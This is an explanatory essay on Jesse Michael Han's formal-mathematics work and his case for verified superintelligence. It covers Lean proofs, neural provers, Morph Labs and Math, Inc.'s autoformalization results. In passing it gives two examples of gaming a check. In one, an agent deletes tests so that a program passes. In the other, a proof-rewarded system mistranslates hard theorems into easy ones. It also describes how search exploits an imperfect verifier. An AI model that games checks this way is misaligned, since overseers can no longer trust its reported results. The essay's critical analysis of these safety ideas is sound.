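# Jesse Michael Han's case for verified superintelligence

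## Formal proof and Han's work on machine provers, 2017–2022

Jesse Michael Han is a mathematician and AI researcher who founded Morph Labs, which builds computing infrastructure for AI agents, and co-founded Math, Inc., whose AI systems turn advanced mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. Han argues that people could trust an AI system, however capable it became, if it wrote its reasoning in a formal language and separate software checked the result. Han calls such a system "verified superintelligence" and models it on formal mathematics, the field in which Han trained.

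### A theorem in Lean

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and which checks every logical step. Han has worked mainly in Lean, an open-source proof assistant that dates from 2013. Here is a complete Lean theorem, to the effect that two different integers have a nonzero difference:

```
theorem diff_ne_zero (m n : ℤ) (h : m ≠ n) : m - n ≠ 0 := by
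  intro h0
  apply h
  exact sub_eq_zero.mp h0
```

The statement, which comes before `:= by`, introduces two integers, assumes that they differ (assumption `h`), and concludes that m − n is not zero. The rest is the proof, which consists of three tactics, or commands that advance a proof. At each point Lean displays the available assumptions and the remaining goal. The proof is by contradiction. The tactic `intro h0` records the supposition that m − n is zero and leaves "false" as the goal. Since `h` rules out m = n, a proof of m = n would supply the contradiction, so `apply h` changes the goal to m = n. The last line proves this using `sub_eq_zero`, an existing lemma that a difference is zero exactly when the two numbers are equal. In *Verified Collaboration* (2025), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, compares writing a proof this way to a game in which the goal is the board and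 each tactic is a move.

Tactics can be long and intricate programs, but nobody has to trust them, because they produce a proof term, a single expression that records the whole argument. For the theorem above, it is `fun h0 => h (sub_eq_zero.mp h0)`. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether this expression proves the statement and accepts or rejects the proof on that basis alone. A bad tactic wastes time, whether it came from a person or a neural network, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Someone who distrusts the kernel can export the proof and run an independent checker, as de Moura points out, or write a new one.

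The lemma `sub_eq_zero` comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which had over 500 contributors and 1.8 million lines of code by May 2025. Chains of lemmas end in axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. There are only a few standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. An author who cannot yet prove a step may write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then issues a warning but lets the rest of the argument proceed, and listing the theorem's axioms later will show the `sorry`.

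Large projects use such gaps to divide the work. Their organisers write a blueprint that splits the proof into small statements and records which depend on which, and contributors then replace each `sorry` with a proof. A speaker in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) likens the mathematician in charge to a program manager who sets the architecture while people around the world "fill the holes".

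The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. If the assumption in the theorem above were mistyped as `m ≠ m`, which is never true, the conclusion would follow immediately, and Lean would accept a theorem that applies to no integers.

### Formal Abstracts: statements without proofs

Han earned a doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh under Thomas Hales, according to AI Engineer's conference biography *Jesse Han*. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres and later led the project that checked the proof by computer. In 2017 he started Formal Abstracts, which aimed to restate the main definitions and results of research papers in machine-readable form, without the proofs. The Sloan Foundation (2018) granted $582,852 for the work, partly in the hope that the translations could help train machine-learning algorithms to read mathematical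 text.

Han joined Hales, Floris van Doorn and Kody Vajjha in the project's first challenge, a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem sorts these groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, into four families. Mathematicians asked for such a classification in 1892 and announced its completion in 2004. The team worked on the definitions and did not attempt the proof. Defining just one of the families, the groups of Lie type, requires a good deal of algebraic geometry. In place of the proof, they used an axiom called `omitted`, from which any proposition follows.

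Van Doorn reported in *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2019) that stating results without proofs takes much less time than a full formalization, but warned that authors must take care not to specify an object too loosely or too tightly. Proving things about a definition tends to reveal when it is wrong, and people who omit the proofs lose that check. When the kernel accepts a statement whose proof is marked `omitted`, this shows only that the statement is well formed.

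### Flypitch and the continuum hypothesis

Flypitch, which Han started in 2018 and van Doorn soon joined, supplied the proofs as well. It concerned the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's 1878 conjecture that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, cannot refute the hypothesis (unless they are themselves contradictory), and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. The hypothesis is therefore called independent of ZFC. In 2019 this independence result was one of six theorems not yet formalized on a list of one hundred that formalizers use to measure progress, as Han and van Doorn note in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2020).

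Nobody can inspect every possible proof, so logicians use models to show that a statement has no proof. A model of ZFC is a structure in which all the axioms hold, and by the soundness theorem anything provable from the axioms holds in every model. A model in which the continuum hypothesis fails therefore shows that ZFC cannot prove it, and a model in which it holds shows that ZFC cannot refute it.

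Han and van Doorn built both with Boolean-valued models, a simplification of Cohen's method that dates from the 1960s. In such a model a sentence φ need not be simply true or false. Its truth value ⟦φ⟧ is an element of a complete Boolean algebra 𝔹, a system of values with a top ⊤ (fully true), a bottom ⊥ (fully false) and operations for "and", "or" and "not", with infinite versions of the first two. An analogy of the logician Dana Scott's, which Han and van Doorn pass on in *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019), may help: think of a truth value as an event in a probability space, and of the members of the model as random sets. Soundness then becomes an inequality. If φ follows from the axioms ψ₁, ψ₂, …, then

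⟦ψ₁⟧ ∧ ⟦ψ₂⟧ ∧ … ≤ ⟦φ⟧.

So if every axiom of ZFC has the value ⊤, every theorem does too, and a sentence with a lower value cannot be proved from ZFC.

The choice of 𝔹 controls which sets the model contains. To make the hypothesis fail, Han and van Doorn started from the functions f that assign 0 or 1 to each pair (ν, n), where n is a natural number and ν ranges over a set of size ℵ₂, the second infinite size above that of the natural numbers. Certain collections of these functions serve as truth values. For each ν there is then a new set of natural numbers, to which n belongs with the truth value {f : f(ν, n) = 1}. This gives ℵ₂ different sets of natural numbers. The hard part was showing that the infinite sizes remain distinct in the model, so that ℵ₁ lies strictly between the size of the natural numbers and the size of the reals. To make the hypothesis hold, they used a second algebra,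 which makes ℵ₁ large enough to match all the sets of natural numbers without adding new sets of natural numbers. Gödel had proved this half differently, and they could find no published account of it in purely Boolean-valued terms.

Textbooks carry out such arguments inside a model of set theory. At the Lean Together meeting, Han (2020), in *A formal proof of the independence of the continuum hypothesis*, rejected the idea of copying them into Lean line by line. This was unnecessary because Lean can define the entire universe of Boolean-valued sets in one short recursive definition, in which a set consists of a type of indices, a function from indices to sets, and a function from indices to truth values. The project still took a year and four days and 20,000 lines of code. Han concluded that it was "maybe not" as easy as hoped, but that the formalization clarified the proofs and that some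 parts of the argument came to light through Lean. When Han (2019), in *Flypitch*, announced the result on the Lean community's forum, one member thought a little over a year was "not bad" for a project that had to begin by defining first-order logic.

The final theorem fits on one line, `independence_of_CH : independent ZFC CH_f`, and a reader who trusts Lean's kernel only has to check what the three terms on the right mean. The usual language of set theory has a single symbol, for membership, but Han and van Doorn added symbols for the empty set, ordered pairs, the natural numbers, power sets and unions. These are all definable, so the additions change nothing of substance, but the two left the formal proof of that to future work. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022), which describes a competing formalization, praises Flypitch as more elegant but objects that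 it assumes a rather strong metatheory. A checked proof is always relative to the system that checks it, and Lean's logic assumes more than ZFC does, though few mathematicians would worry about this.

### Neural networks as guides to search

Han's next work put a neural network inside an automatic prover. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds an assignment of true and false to its variables that satisfies it, or proves that none exists. It guesses values tens of thousands of times a second and learns a new constraint from each contradiction. No network can run that fast, so in *Enhancing SAT solvers with glue variable predictions*, work done at Amazon Web Services, Han (2020) ran one only at intervals. The network predicted which variables would appear in the most useful learned constraints, and the solver reordered its guesses accordingly. On two competition benchmarks, the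 modified solver scored 1.67% and 1.38% better than the original, a leading solver called CaDiCaL. For comparison, the gap between first and second place in recent competitions averaged 1.15%. The network affected only the order of the search, so a poor prediction could slow the solver down but could not make its answer wrong.

Theorem proving in Lean offered the same division of labour in a much larger domain. In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) trained a language model at OpenAI to choose tactics. Each training example paired a goal with the tactic that a human author had typed at that point. Examples were scarce. By one estimate they cite, formalizing mathematics takes 2.5 person-years per megabyte. Lean's core library and Mathlib together yielded about 128,000 examples, so few that a large model soon starts to memorise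 them and stops improving on new theorems.

Han and colleagues addressed this by turning proof terms into exercises with known answers. For example, blanking out the last part of the term from the theorem above leaves `fun h0 => h _`. Lean can infer that the gap needs a proof of m = n and can list the assumptions available there. This gives several exercises: filling the gap, stating what the missing piece proves, naming the next lemma, and picking out the assumptions that the missing piece uses. They repeated this at every branch of every proof term in the library. Adding other tasks, such as writing out an abbreviated expression in full or guessing a theorem's name from its statement, gave them nine kinds of exercise and roughly 21 million examples without new human work.

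They then shuffled these with the human tactics, marked each example with a keyword for its task, and trained a model on the mixture. The model had 837 million parameters and had already been trained on general web text and on mathematical writing and code.

At test time, the model received a goal and proposed several tactics with scores. Lean ran them, discarded those that raised errors, and put the resulting goals into a queue. The search then took the most promising goal from the queue. It ended when no goals remained, or when it ran out of candidates or rounds or reached the ten-minute limit. Han and colleagues tested the model on 3,071 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training examples.

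| Method | Test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Search with a fixed list of tactics, no neural network | 9.9% |
| Model trained on human tactics only | 32.2% |
| Extracted tasks first, human tactics afterwards | 44.0% |
| Extracted tasks and human tactics together | 48.4% |

Han and colleagues checked whether the extra data merely kept the model from memorising. A model trained on the human tactics alone, with a standard technique against memorisation, scored only 33.6%, so the model had learned something from the extracted tasks. They also found that some test theorems appeared in the web text. When they excluded every suspect case, the best score fell by one point, to 47.4%. In a harder test, the model proved 37.1% of the 2,807 theorems added to Mathlib in the five weeks after they collected their data. Many new entries in a library are routine, however, and the fixed list of tactics proved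 21.8%, so the difference between the two scores is a fairer measure of what the model contributed.

Lean users could try the model through a tool called lean-gptf. A user stuck on a proof could type a special tactic, which sent the current goal to OpenAI's model and ran a simplified form of the search on the replies. More than a third of the proofs the model found in the experiments were shorter than the human originals, and a small hand-checked sample of these led to 19 contributions to Mathlib. Users called some of the new proofs "nontrivial" and "clever".

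### miniF2F and learning from one's own proofs

Nobody could compare scores on Mathlib with scores from other proof assistants, whose libraries contained different theorems. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) therefore provided a common set of 488 competition and textbook problems, half for validation and half for testing. Zheng, Han and Polu drew on the International Mathematical Olympiad, two American competitions, MATH (an existing collection of school-level problems), and exercises of their own. Their target was the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that receives olympiad problems in formal language, returns formal proofs, and wins a gold medal.

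OpenAI's prover solved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean with one attempt each and 29.2% with eight. In Metamath, a system without tactics, a similar model with comparable training solved 1.3% and 1.6%. Zheng and colleagues attributed the difference to Lean's high-level tactics. One problem was to prove that ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2. Lean has a tactic for inequalities that fails on this problem unaided, but the model called it with the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The last fact is the key idea, because it gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, and the tactic did the algebra. The model generally could not solve problems that required more than two such ideas.

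They also compared the formal prover with GPT-3, a larger model that answered MATH problems in ordinary language. GPT-3 had scored 6.0% in algebra and 3.9% in number theory, while the prover scored 51.4% and 41.7% on the formal versions. This comparison overstates the prover's advantage. When a problem asked for a number, the formal statement usually contained the answer, so the prover only had to confirm it. The fixed list of tactics, which used no neural network, also scored 30% or more in both subjects.

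The next step was to train the prover on proofs it had found itself. Game-playing programs improve by playing against themselves, which always provides an opponent of the right strength. A theorem prover has no opponent, and it learns nothing if all the statements it is given are too hard. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) therefore supplied statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. The current model searched for a proof of each statement. The program kept the proofs that Lean accepted, removed duplicates, and added their steps to the human tactics. It then retrained the base model on the enlarged collection, and the new model tried the same statements again and could prove some that had previously been too hard. The model also learned to estimate how much of a proof remained, so that the search favoured goals likely to have short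 proofs.

Eight rounds of this on about 25,000 Mathlib statements raised the share of held-out library theorems proved in a single attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%. Polu and colleagues found that the loop did much better than a version that used the same amount of computing for more search without retraining. Progress on Mathlib led to only slow improvement on miniF2F. With an additional set of hand-picked and manually formalized problems, the system set a new record on miniF2F and solved several olympiad problems.

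By late 2025 the strongest provers could handle nearly every formal statement in the original miniF2F, and the benchmark is now more interesting for its mistakes. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) set a longer task, in which AI systems had to read each problem in ordinary language, translate it into Lean and then prove it. The best accuracy was 40%. They traced much of the shortfall to mismatches between the English and Lean versions, which they found in more than half of the problems. On their corrected set, accuracy rose to 70%. Some mismatches may have come from deliberate choices, such as writing the answer into the statement. Even so, trained people had written the Lean statements, each taking about fifteen minutes to write and half as long to review, and the kernel could not have caught any of the mismatches.

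### A checker, and not enough to check

These systems could be useful without being reliable. Most of the tactics a model proposed could be worthless, because Lean discarded the failures with little computation and its kernel checked the rest. Han later drew a general argument about AI from this, in which the verifier is modeled on the kernel.

The shortage of formal mathematics was harder to solve. Han and colleagues warned in 2021 that a prover trained on a fixed library, whether by their own method or by reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries, is scored, and is adjusted towards what scored well), would eventually run out of theorems to learn from as it improved. A year later Polu and colleagues suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to producing enough new statements of the right difficulty. They had written some of their statements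 by hand, and named machine translation from informal to formal mathematics as one way to get more. Math, Inc. later built its Gauss agent for that task.

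## The case for verified superintelligence, 2023–2025

After leaving OpenAI, Han founded Morph Labs, which at first made tools for programmers and Lean users. In 2023 it released Morph Prover v0-7B, a language model for writing Lean code, and Rift, an open-source server that let AI coding assistants work inside a programmer's editor. Morph also launched Moogle, which Miranda, in the biography *Brando Miranda*, calls the first search engine for verified code in Lean. By 2025 its main business was Morph Cloud, which rents out computers for AI agents to work on.

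### Infinibranch and the chess demonstration

Han's earlier provers could search freely because Lean lets a program return to the previous goal and try again when a tactic doesn't lead to a proof. An agent that operates an ordinary computer, however, may be unable to restore the old state after it deletes a file or changes a setting.

Morph's answer was Infinibranch, the technology underneath Morph Cloud. The agent works inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own memory and disk. Infinibranch saves the machine's entire state as a snapshot and can start many copies from it. An agent that is unsure which of five links to click can try each one in a separate copy, keep the copy with the best result and discard the rest. In *The infrastructure for the singularity*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2025, Han (2025) said that copying took a fraction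 of a second and promised a successor that would need only milliseconds. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo anything the agent has done outside the machine, such as sending an email.

The idea suits theorem proving because many agents can work on different parts of a proof at once. According to AI Engineer's *Morph Labs*, Math, Inc. credits Infinibranch with supporting thousands of simultaneous agents, each running its own copy of Lean.

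In the talk, however, Han demonstrated it on chess. In the first run, an agent reasoned about a position using two programs. One held the board, and the other, a "very restricted" chess engine that Han called the verifier, scored positions. The agent got stuck on a line of play that looked better than similar lines but was not the best available. In the second run, the agent could split the problem among sub-agents, each with an identical copy of the environment. It then combined their results and found what Han said was the correct move.

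Han added that the second run took less wall-clock time, but gave no timings or controlled comparison. A swarm of agents also uses more computation than a single agent, so the demonstration cannot show how much of the improvement came from branching and how much from the extra computation.

The chess engine also differs from Lean's kernel as a verifier, because it only estimates who is winning and can be wrong. An agent that searches widely for high scores will find good moves, but it will also find moves that the engine overrates, and more searching makes both more likely. A correct kernel has no such errors to exploit, and Han's argument about AI safety needs a verifier of that kind.

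### The argument in six steps

Han turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, near the end of the talk. The full case draws on this talk and two unsigned company texts, Morph's 2025 essay *Verified Superintelligence* and Math, Inc.'s vision page. Only the first two steps below are in Han's own words.

1. Alignment is a problem of language. Han said that all problems around alignment "can be traced to the insufficiencies of our language", and described natural language as a "Faustian bargain" that developers had made to get capable models. This is an assertion. Han credited the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein with the insight but gave no example of a failure that a better language would have prevented.

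2. Superintelligence therefore needs a new language, computational in nature, that allows "algorithmic guarantees of the correctness of outputs". A verified superintelligence would think for very long periods, use formal verification software to examine and improve its own reasoning, and give its answers in this language so that an algorithm could check them. Lean shows that such a language is possible for mathematics. For everything else Han asserted the need, and conceded that nobody had yet devised the language.

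3. Current training cannot go much further. Morph's essay says that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning "have hit a fundamental wall", because they improve only on problems whose answers somebody can already verify. A mathematics problem needs a known solution and a coding problem needs tests. The essay argues for this step, and later events can test it.

4. Autoformalization removes the wall. It turns the mathematics in books and papers into an enormous supply of tasks that software can mark. In Math, Inc.'s *A new dawn*, the vision page, checked proofs "double as clear reward signals for reinforcement learning". This too is argued, and Han's work at OpenAI provides some evidence for it.

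5. Safety then no longer requires trust in the model. If people can check every output independently, Morph's essay reasons, they need no "faith in their training process or architecture". The essay calls this trustless alignment. Morph made a smaller version of the claim for Trinity, its first autoformalization system, whose results require "no trust in the AI system itself", in a passage quoted by Shkotin (2025), in *Trinity*. For proofs the argument is sound, given a correct kernel and the right statement. For safety in general it is an assertion, and some critics would call the result containment and not alignment.

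6. The method extends from mathematics to software and science, and ends in "superintelligence aligned by default". Math, Inc. gives reasons for the extension to software, where companies already verify some critical programs. It asserts the rest.

Han gives no example for the first step. One would be an agent that is asked to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests. The request was loose, and a formal specification that fixed the tests and described the program's intended behaviour would have ruled out the deletion. But an AI system could also understand a request perfectly and do something else because training had given it other aims. More precise language would not prevent that, although a check on the output might catch it.

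The rest of Han's argument requires people to be able to write down what they want precisely enough for software to check, which is already a lot to ask. It does not depend on the claim that *all* alignment problems come from language.

The last step, which Math, Inc. sums up as "Solve math, solve everything", is the hardest to accept. The company's list of problems that logic could settle includes program behaviour, chip design, game strategy and protein folding. A program is a formal object, so a proof about it can cover everything its code does, provided the machine running it behaves as assumed. But a proof about protein folding concerns a mathematical model of a protein, and only experiments can show whether real proteins behave like the model.

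The vision page nearly acknowledges this. It says solutions must be verified, meaning they logically satisfy a formal specification, and validated, meaning they meet the informal demands of the task. Lean can handle verification. Math, Inc. promises systems that will do both continuously and "in a demonstrable and guaranteed manner", but does not explain how anyone could guarantee that a solution meets a demand nobody has formalized. The phrase "aligned by default" comes at the end of a long sentence about verified models of complex systems, and the page does not discuss it further.

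### How written mathematics would become training data

Most mathematics problems that developers use in reinforcement learning come with an answer key. The model produces a number, a program compares it with the key, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a match. This also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it doesn't work for problems whose answers nobody knows. A proof in Lean doesn't need an answer key, because Lean's kernel can check a proof that no human has seen.

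Suppose that a textbook says that the product of two odd numbers is odd. An autoformalization system would first translate the sentence into a Lean statement:

```
theorem odd_mul_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Odd (m * n) := by
  sorry
```

The system then follows the same loop that Polu, Han and colleagues ran with some success in 2022. It searches for a proof to replace the `sorry`, trains on the proofs the kernel accepts, and tries again. Unlike in the 2022 work, each proved theorem also joins a library that later proofs can use, and the improved model can move on to harder books.

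Han's proof-term exercises had extracted more data from an existing library, whereas translation would enlarge the library. Math, Inc. estimates that Mathlib is equivalent to fifty textbooks and expects its successor to be a hundred times larger, and larger still if it includes software and scientific research.

The kernel cannot check whether a translation is faithful, so a system rewarded only for accepted proofs would benefit from translating hard theorems into easy ones, for instance by adding an assumption that `m` is even, which contradicts `hm`. Christian Szegedy, who later joined Morph, allowed for this when he proposed a similar loop in 2020. His system would generate several candidate translations, keep those it could prove, and then check whether their meaning matched the original text. That last check requires judgement by a person or another model, so the training loop still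 requires some trust in the translation from English to Lean.

Correctness alone also doesn't make a theorem worth proving. A computer can produce true statements about sums of small integers forever and learn almost nothing. Math, Inc. proposes to reward theorems for their place in the library's network of results, so that a theorem counts for more if many others depend on it. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. A proof would have immediately established hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had derived by assuming it. The company would also reward compression, meaning new definitions that unify and shorten what is already in the library. Its model is Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry in the 1960s.

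This is a sensible answer to the problem of trivial theorems, but only a sketch. The vision page gives no formula for a theorem's value and reports no experiment. Simply counting a theorem's dependents would not be enough, since an elementary lemma like `sub_eq_zero` may have far more dependents than a deep theorem from current research.

### Did the models hit a wall?

Morph published its essay in 2025, just before AI systems began to contribute regularly to mathematical research, and much of this work was in ordinary language. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question that had been open for 42 years. Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function builds up speed as it goes downhill, and nobody had proved that it always settles at the bottom instead of overshooting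 for ever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful parts, which Ryu fed back to it. He had a proof of a simplified version after about twelve hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof, whose organisers had picked questions unlikely to be in the training data.

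The unit-distance problem is a harder case for the essay. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with a well-chosen spacing gives more, by a factor that grows very slowly with n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample in a paper that its model had generated.

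The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has spent years urging colleagues to use Lean, immediately wanted to know whether anyone had formalized the counterexample, but nobody had. Less than a week later, on 26 May, Mike Freedman, a Fields medallist and chief science officer of the company Logical Intelligence, told him that the company's system had autoformalized the entire paper. Buzzard and a postdoctoral colleague, Thomas Browning, looked at the code and agreed that it had. The model had found the counterexample without needing to write in a formal language, and Lean was used afterwards to check the finished argument.

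That summer, a mathematician also used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes the counterexample as a function in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition but sends several points to the same place. Anyone can confirm this with a computer algebra program. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* also reports refutations of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell's, both announced in the last ten days of July.

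The essay was wrong if it meant that models would stop improving until their training moved into formal language. A more defensible reading is that the wall concerned what training can reward, not the language in which a model thinks. A model may write in English and still owe much of its skill to problems that software could mark. An August 2026 preprint, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, supports this view. It finds that the large gains from reinforcement learning have come in mathematics and code, where programs can check outcomes automatically, and says that open-ended tasks remain difficult because reliable rewards are harder to obtain.

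Ryu's experience supports Han's case in another way. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told Quanta Magazine. An expert can do this for one conversation but not for thousands of long proofs, and the better the models become, the more there is to check. In the same article, Terence Tao, who is enthusiastic about these tools, warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Automatic checking would help separate the successes from the failures, and the unit-distance paper shows that it can now be done within days of a discovery.

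This reply preserves the case for checking but loses an attractive part of Morph's argument. If formal training were the only way past the wall, every developer would have to adopt it to stay competitive, and they would gain safety along with capability. Models that make discoveries in ordinary language remove much of that pressure. Developers can formalize the results afterwards or not at all, and those who want outputs checked for safety will have to be willing to pay for it.

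### Szegedy's version and the Magi-1 model

Han announced in the June 2025 talk that Christian Szegedy was joining Morph as chief scientist. Szegedy had helped invent batch normalization, a widely used technique for training neural networks, while at Google, and had co-founded Elon Musk's xAI, which he left in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

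That September, Szegedy made the case in a podcast episode, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). According to the host's summary, current models' informal reasoning is "prone to errors and subversion", while formal systems offer provably correct reasoning. The host describes autoformalization as both a route to safer AI and a way to create the checkable data needed to train models that surpass human scientists in specialised domains.

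Szegedy's argument overlaps with Han's but has a different starting point. Han derived the need for formal language from a general claim about alignment. Szegedy, as the host reports it, objects to faulty and corruptible reasoning, a narrower problem that a proof checker plainly addresses. His goal is also more limited, at least in the summary, since a system could surpass scientists in certain fields without surpassing people at everything.

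They also spoke differently about what AI is. The host described Szegedy's ultimate vision as AI being "a tool that helps humanity understand itself". Han had opened the June talk by saying the technology was developing "not just intelligence, but also sapience and arguably personhood", and by asking what would follow if people had more empathy for the machine. Han did not connect this with the later proposal to check everything the machine produces.

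Szegedy afterwards moved to Math, Inc. An article that the user nymnympseudonym reposted to an online forum gives this affiliation and quotes a prediction that the problem-solving side of mathematics "will basically vanish". AletheAI's undated *Leadership* page lists Szegedy as that company's co-founder and chief executive. *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, written by the investor Dahme after February 2026, names Han and the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman but not Szegedy, which would fit his having left Math, Inc. by then.

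Han had also told the June audience that the demonstrations used early versions of a model called Magi-1. He said Morph would train it from the ground up to branch its environment and verify its reasoning, and would release it in the first quarter of 2026. Magi-1 does not seem to have become a public product. AI Engineer's profile of Morph, checked against company sources on 28 August 2026, describes virtual machines, subscriptions and metered computing, but does not mention a Magi model. The profile uses the past tense for Morph's work on models that write Lean.

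## Translating mathematics into checked code, 2025–2026

Morph produced more results in autoformalization than with Magi-1. In June 2025 its system Trinity wrote 3,500 lines of Lean that proved a theorem in number theory. By February 2026 Gauss, an agent built by Han's next company, had produced a development more than fifty times as long. These results are the best evidence that machines can turn large amounts of written mathematics into checked code, as Han's argument requires, though the machine's share of the work varied considerably between them.

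### Trinity and the abc conjecture

Trinity's theorem, due to Nicolaas de Bruijn, is relevant to the abc conjecture, which concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c, written rad(abc), is usually larger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9 it is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, but for 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture is that for any ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have rad(abc) < c^(1−ε).

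De Bruijn's theorem shows that exceptions are rare. In Trinity's version, for ε below 1/100 and N large enough, there are at most C × N^(2/3) exceptional triples with no number above N. For N = 1,000,000, the bound is 10,000 × C, against roughly 3 × 10¹¹ coprime triples. The theorem doesn't specify C or how large N must be, so it gives no numerical bound for N = 1,000,000. When N doubles, the number of coprime triples roughly quadruples, but the bound rises only by a factor of about 1.6. The theorem still allows infinitely many exceptions, which the conjecture rules out.

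Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always*, the description accompanying the code, calls the formalization "completely machine-generated" but also mentions a "human-supplied blueprint". On the Lean forum, Srinivas (2025) wondered in *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture* how much "Ouija boarding" had gone into this blueprint, meaning how much people had kept editing the plan until the machine produced the desired proof. Jason Rute, Han's co-author on the 2021 prover, remarked that Morph's blog post made it sound as though Trinity had started from the paper alone. As Kevin Buzzard understood it, though, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had broken the proof into a series of statements ending with `theorem67`. For each statement, Lichtman listed the earlier ones it used but did not supply the proof. The team also added detail where Trinity got stuck, though apparently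 not often.

Bhavik Mehta, who formalizes mathematics at Imperial College London, checked the result. Mehta and a colleague had written their own Lean definitions for the problem before any AI was involved. Mehta proved in Lean that Trinity's definitions matched these, then derived a human-written version of the theorem from Trinity's "monster" proof. This is a good way to deal with machine-written statements, because a reader who trusts the human definitions can ignore Trinity's. The code also passed lean4checker, a program that runs finished proofs through Lean's kernel again.

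### Gauss and the prime number theorem

Math, Inc. started in late summer 2025, with Han as chief executive and a team that included Lichtman and Auguste Poiroux, a doctoral student in Lausanne. DARPA, the US defence research agency, supports the company's work on Gauss through Expmath, a programme that aims to speed up mathematics.

In September the company announced that Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem says that there are roughly x / log x primes up to x. For a million this gives about 72,400, while the true count is 78,498. A better approximation, the logarithmic integral Li(x), gives about 78,600. The strong theorem limits how far this can be from the true count, π(x):

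|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · x · exp(−c√(log x)),

for some positive constants C and c. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set the formalization as a challenge in January 2024, as Lichtman and Han (2025), in *Gauss*, told a seminar at MIT. It took about three weeks and came to roughly 25,000 lines, with 1,100 theorems and definitions. Math, Inc. describes the human contribution as "targeted human scaffolding".

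Gauss had substantial human help. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, told the Lean forum that people had written the blueprint, although a language model had drafted some of its informal proofs. Gauss generated four of the files and adapted three others from Kontorovich and Tao's project, repairing the proofs after people changed a few statements. When Gauss failed to prove a statement, it returned an analysis of whether the Lean version was wrong, the step was too big, or the original statement was false. A mathematician then corrected the statement or added intermediate ones. Thomas Hales, Han's former supervisor, therefore calls the result a "quasi-autoformalization" in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

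Staff at Math, Inc. checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Rute gave the forum a toy example of what can go wrong. A system asked to state that a half is less than one might write `1/2 < 1`. Lean treats these as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so it accepts a true but useless theorem that zero is less than one. Poiroux confirmed that errors of this general kind had occurred a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas in later steps and sometimes used them.

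Math, Inc. compared its three weeks with the 18 months the human project had taken, which some Lean users found unfair. The human volunteers had been learning Lean as they went, and Gauss used some of their code. Comparing versions of Gauss is a fairer way to measure progress. Han reported that a version from January 2026 repeated the work in two to three days.

### Sphere packing

The next target was the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Centring the spheres on the points of a lattice called E₈ fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about a quarter. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no packing is denser, and later won a Fields Medal for the proof.

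The proof reduces a question about all possible packings to the construction of one function. Take a smooth, rapidly decaying function f on d-dimensional space that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least distance 1 from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that no packing can then have a density above

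f(0) / f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½).

Viazovska found an f for which this limit is exactly π⁴/384. She built it from two functions, a and b, where the Fourier transform of a is a and the Fourier transform of b is −b.

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began to formalize the proof in March 2024. By the time Gauss took over, their team had a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions and the statement of the main theorem. They had not yet proved the special property of a and b. That proof requires moving integrals from one path to another, and some of the paths touch a line on which the functions are undefined. In five days, Gauss proved the property and everything else that remained, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), which Poiroux co-wrote. The human team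 had expected to need another six months.

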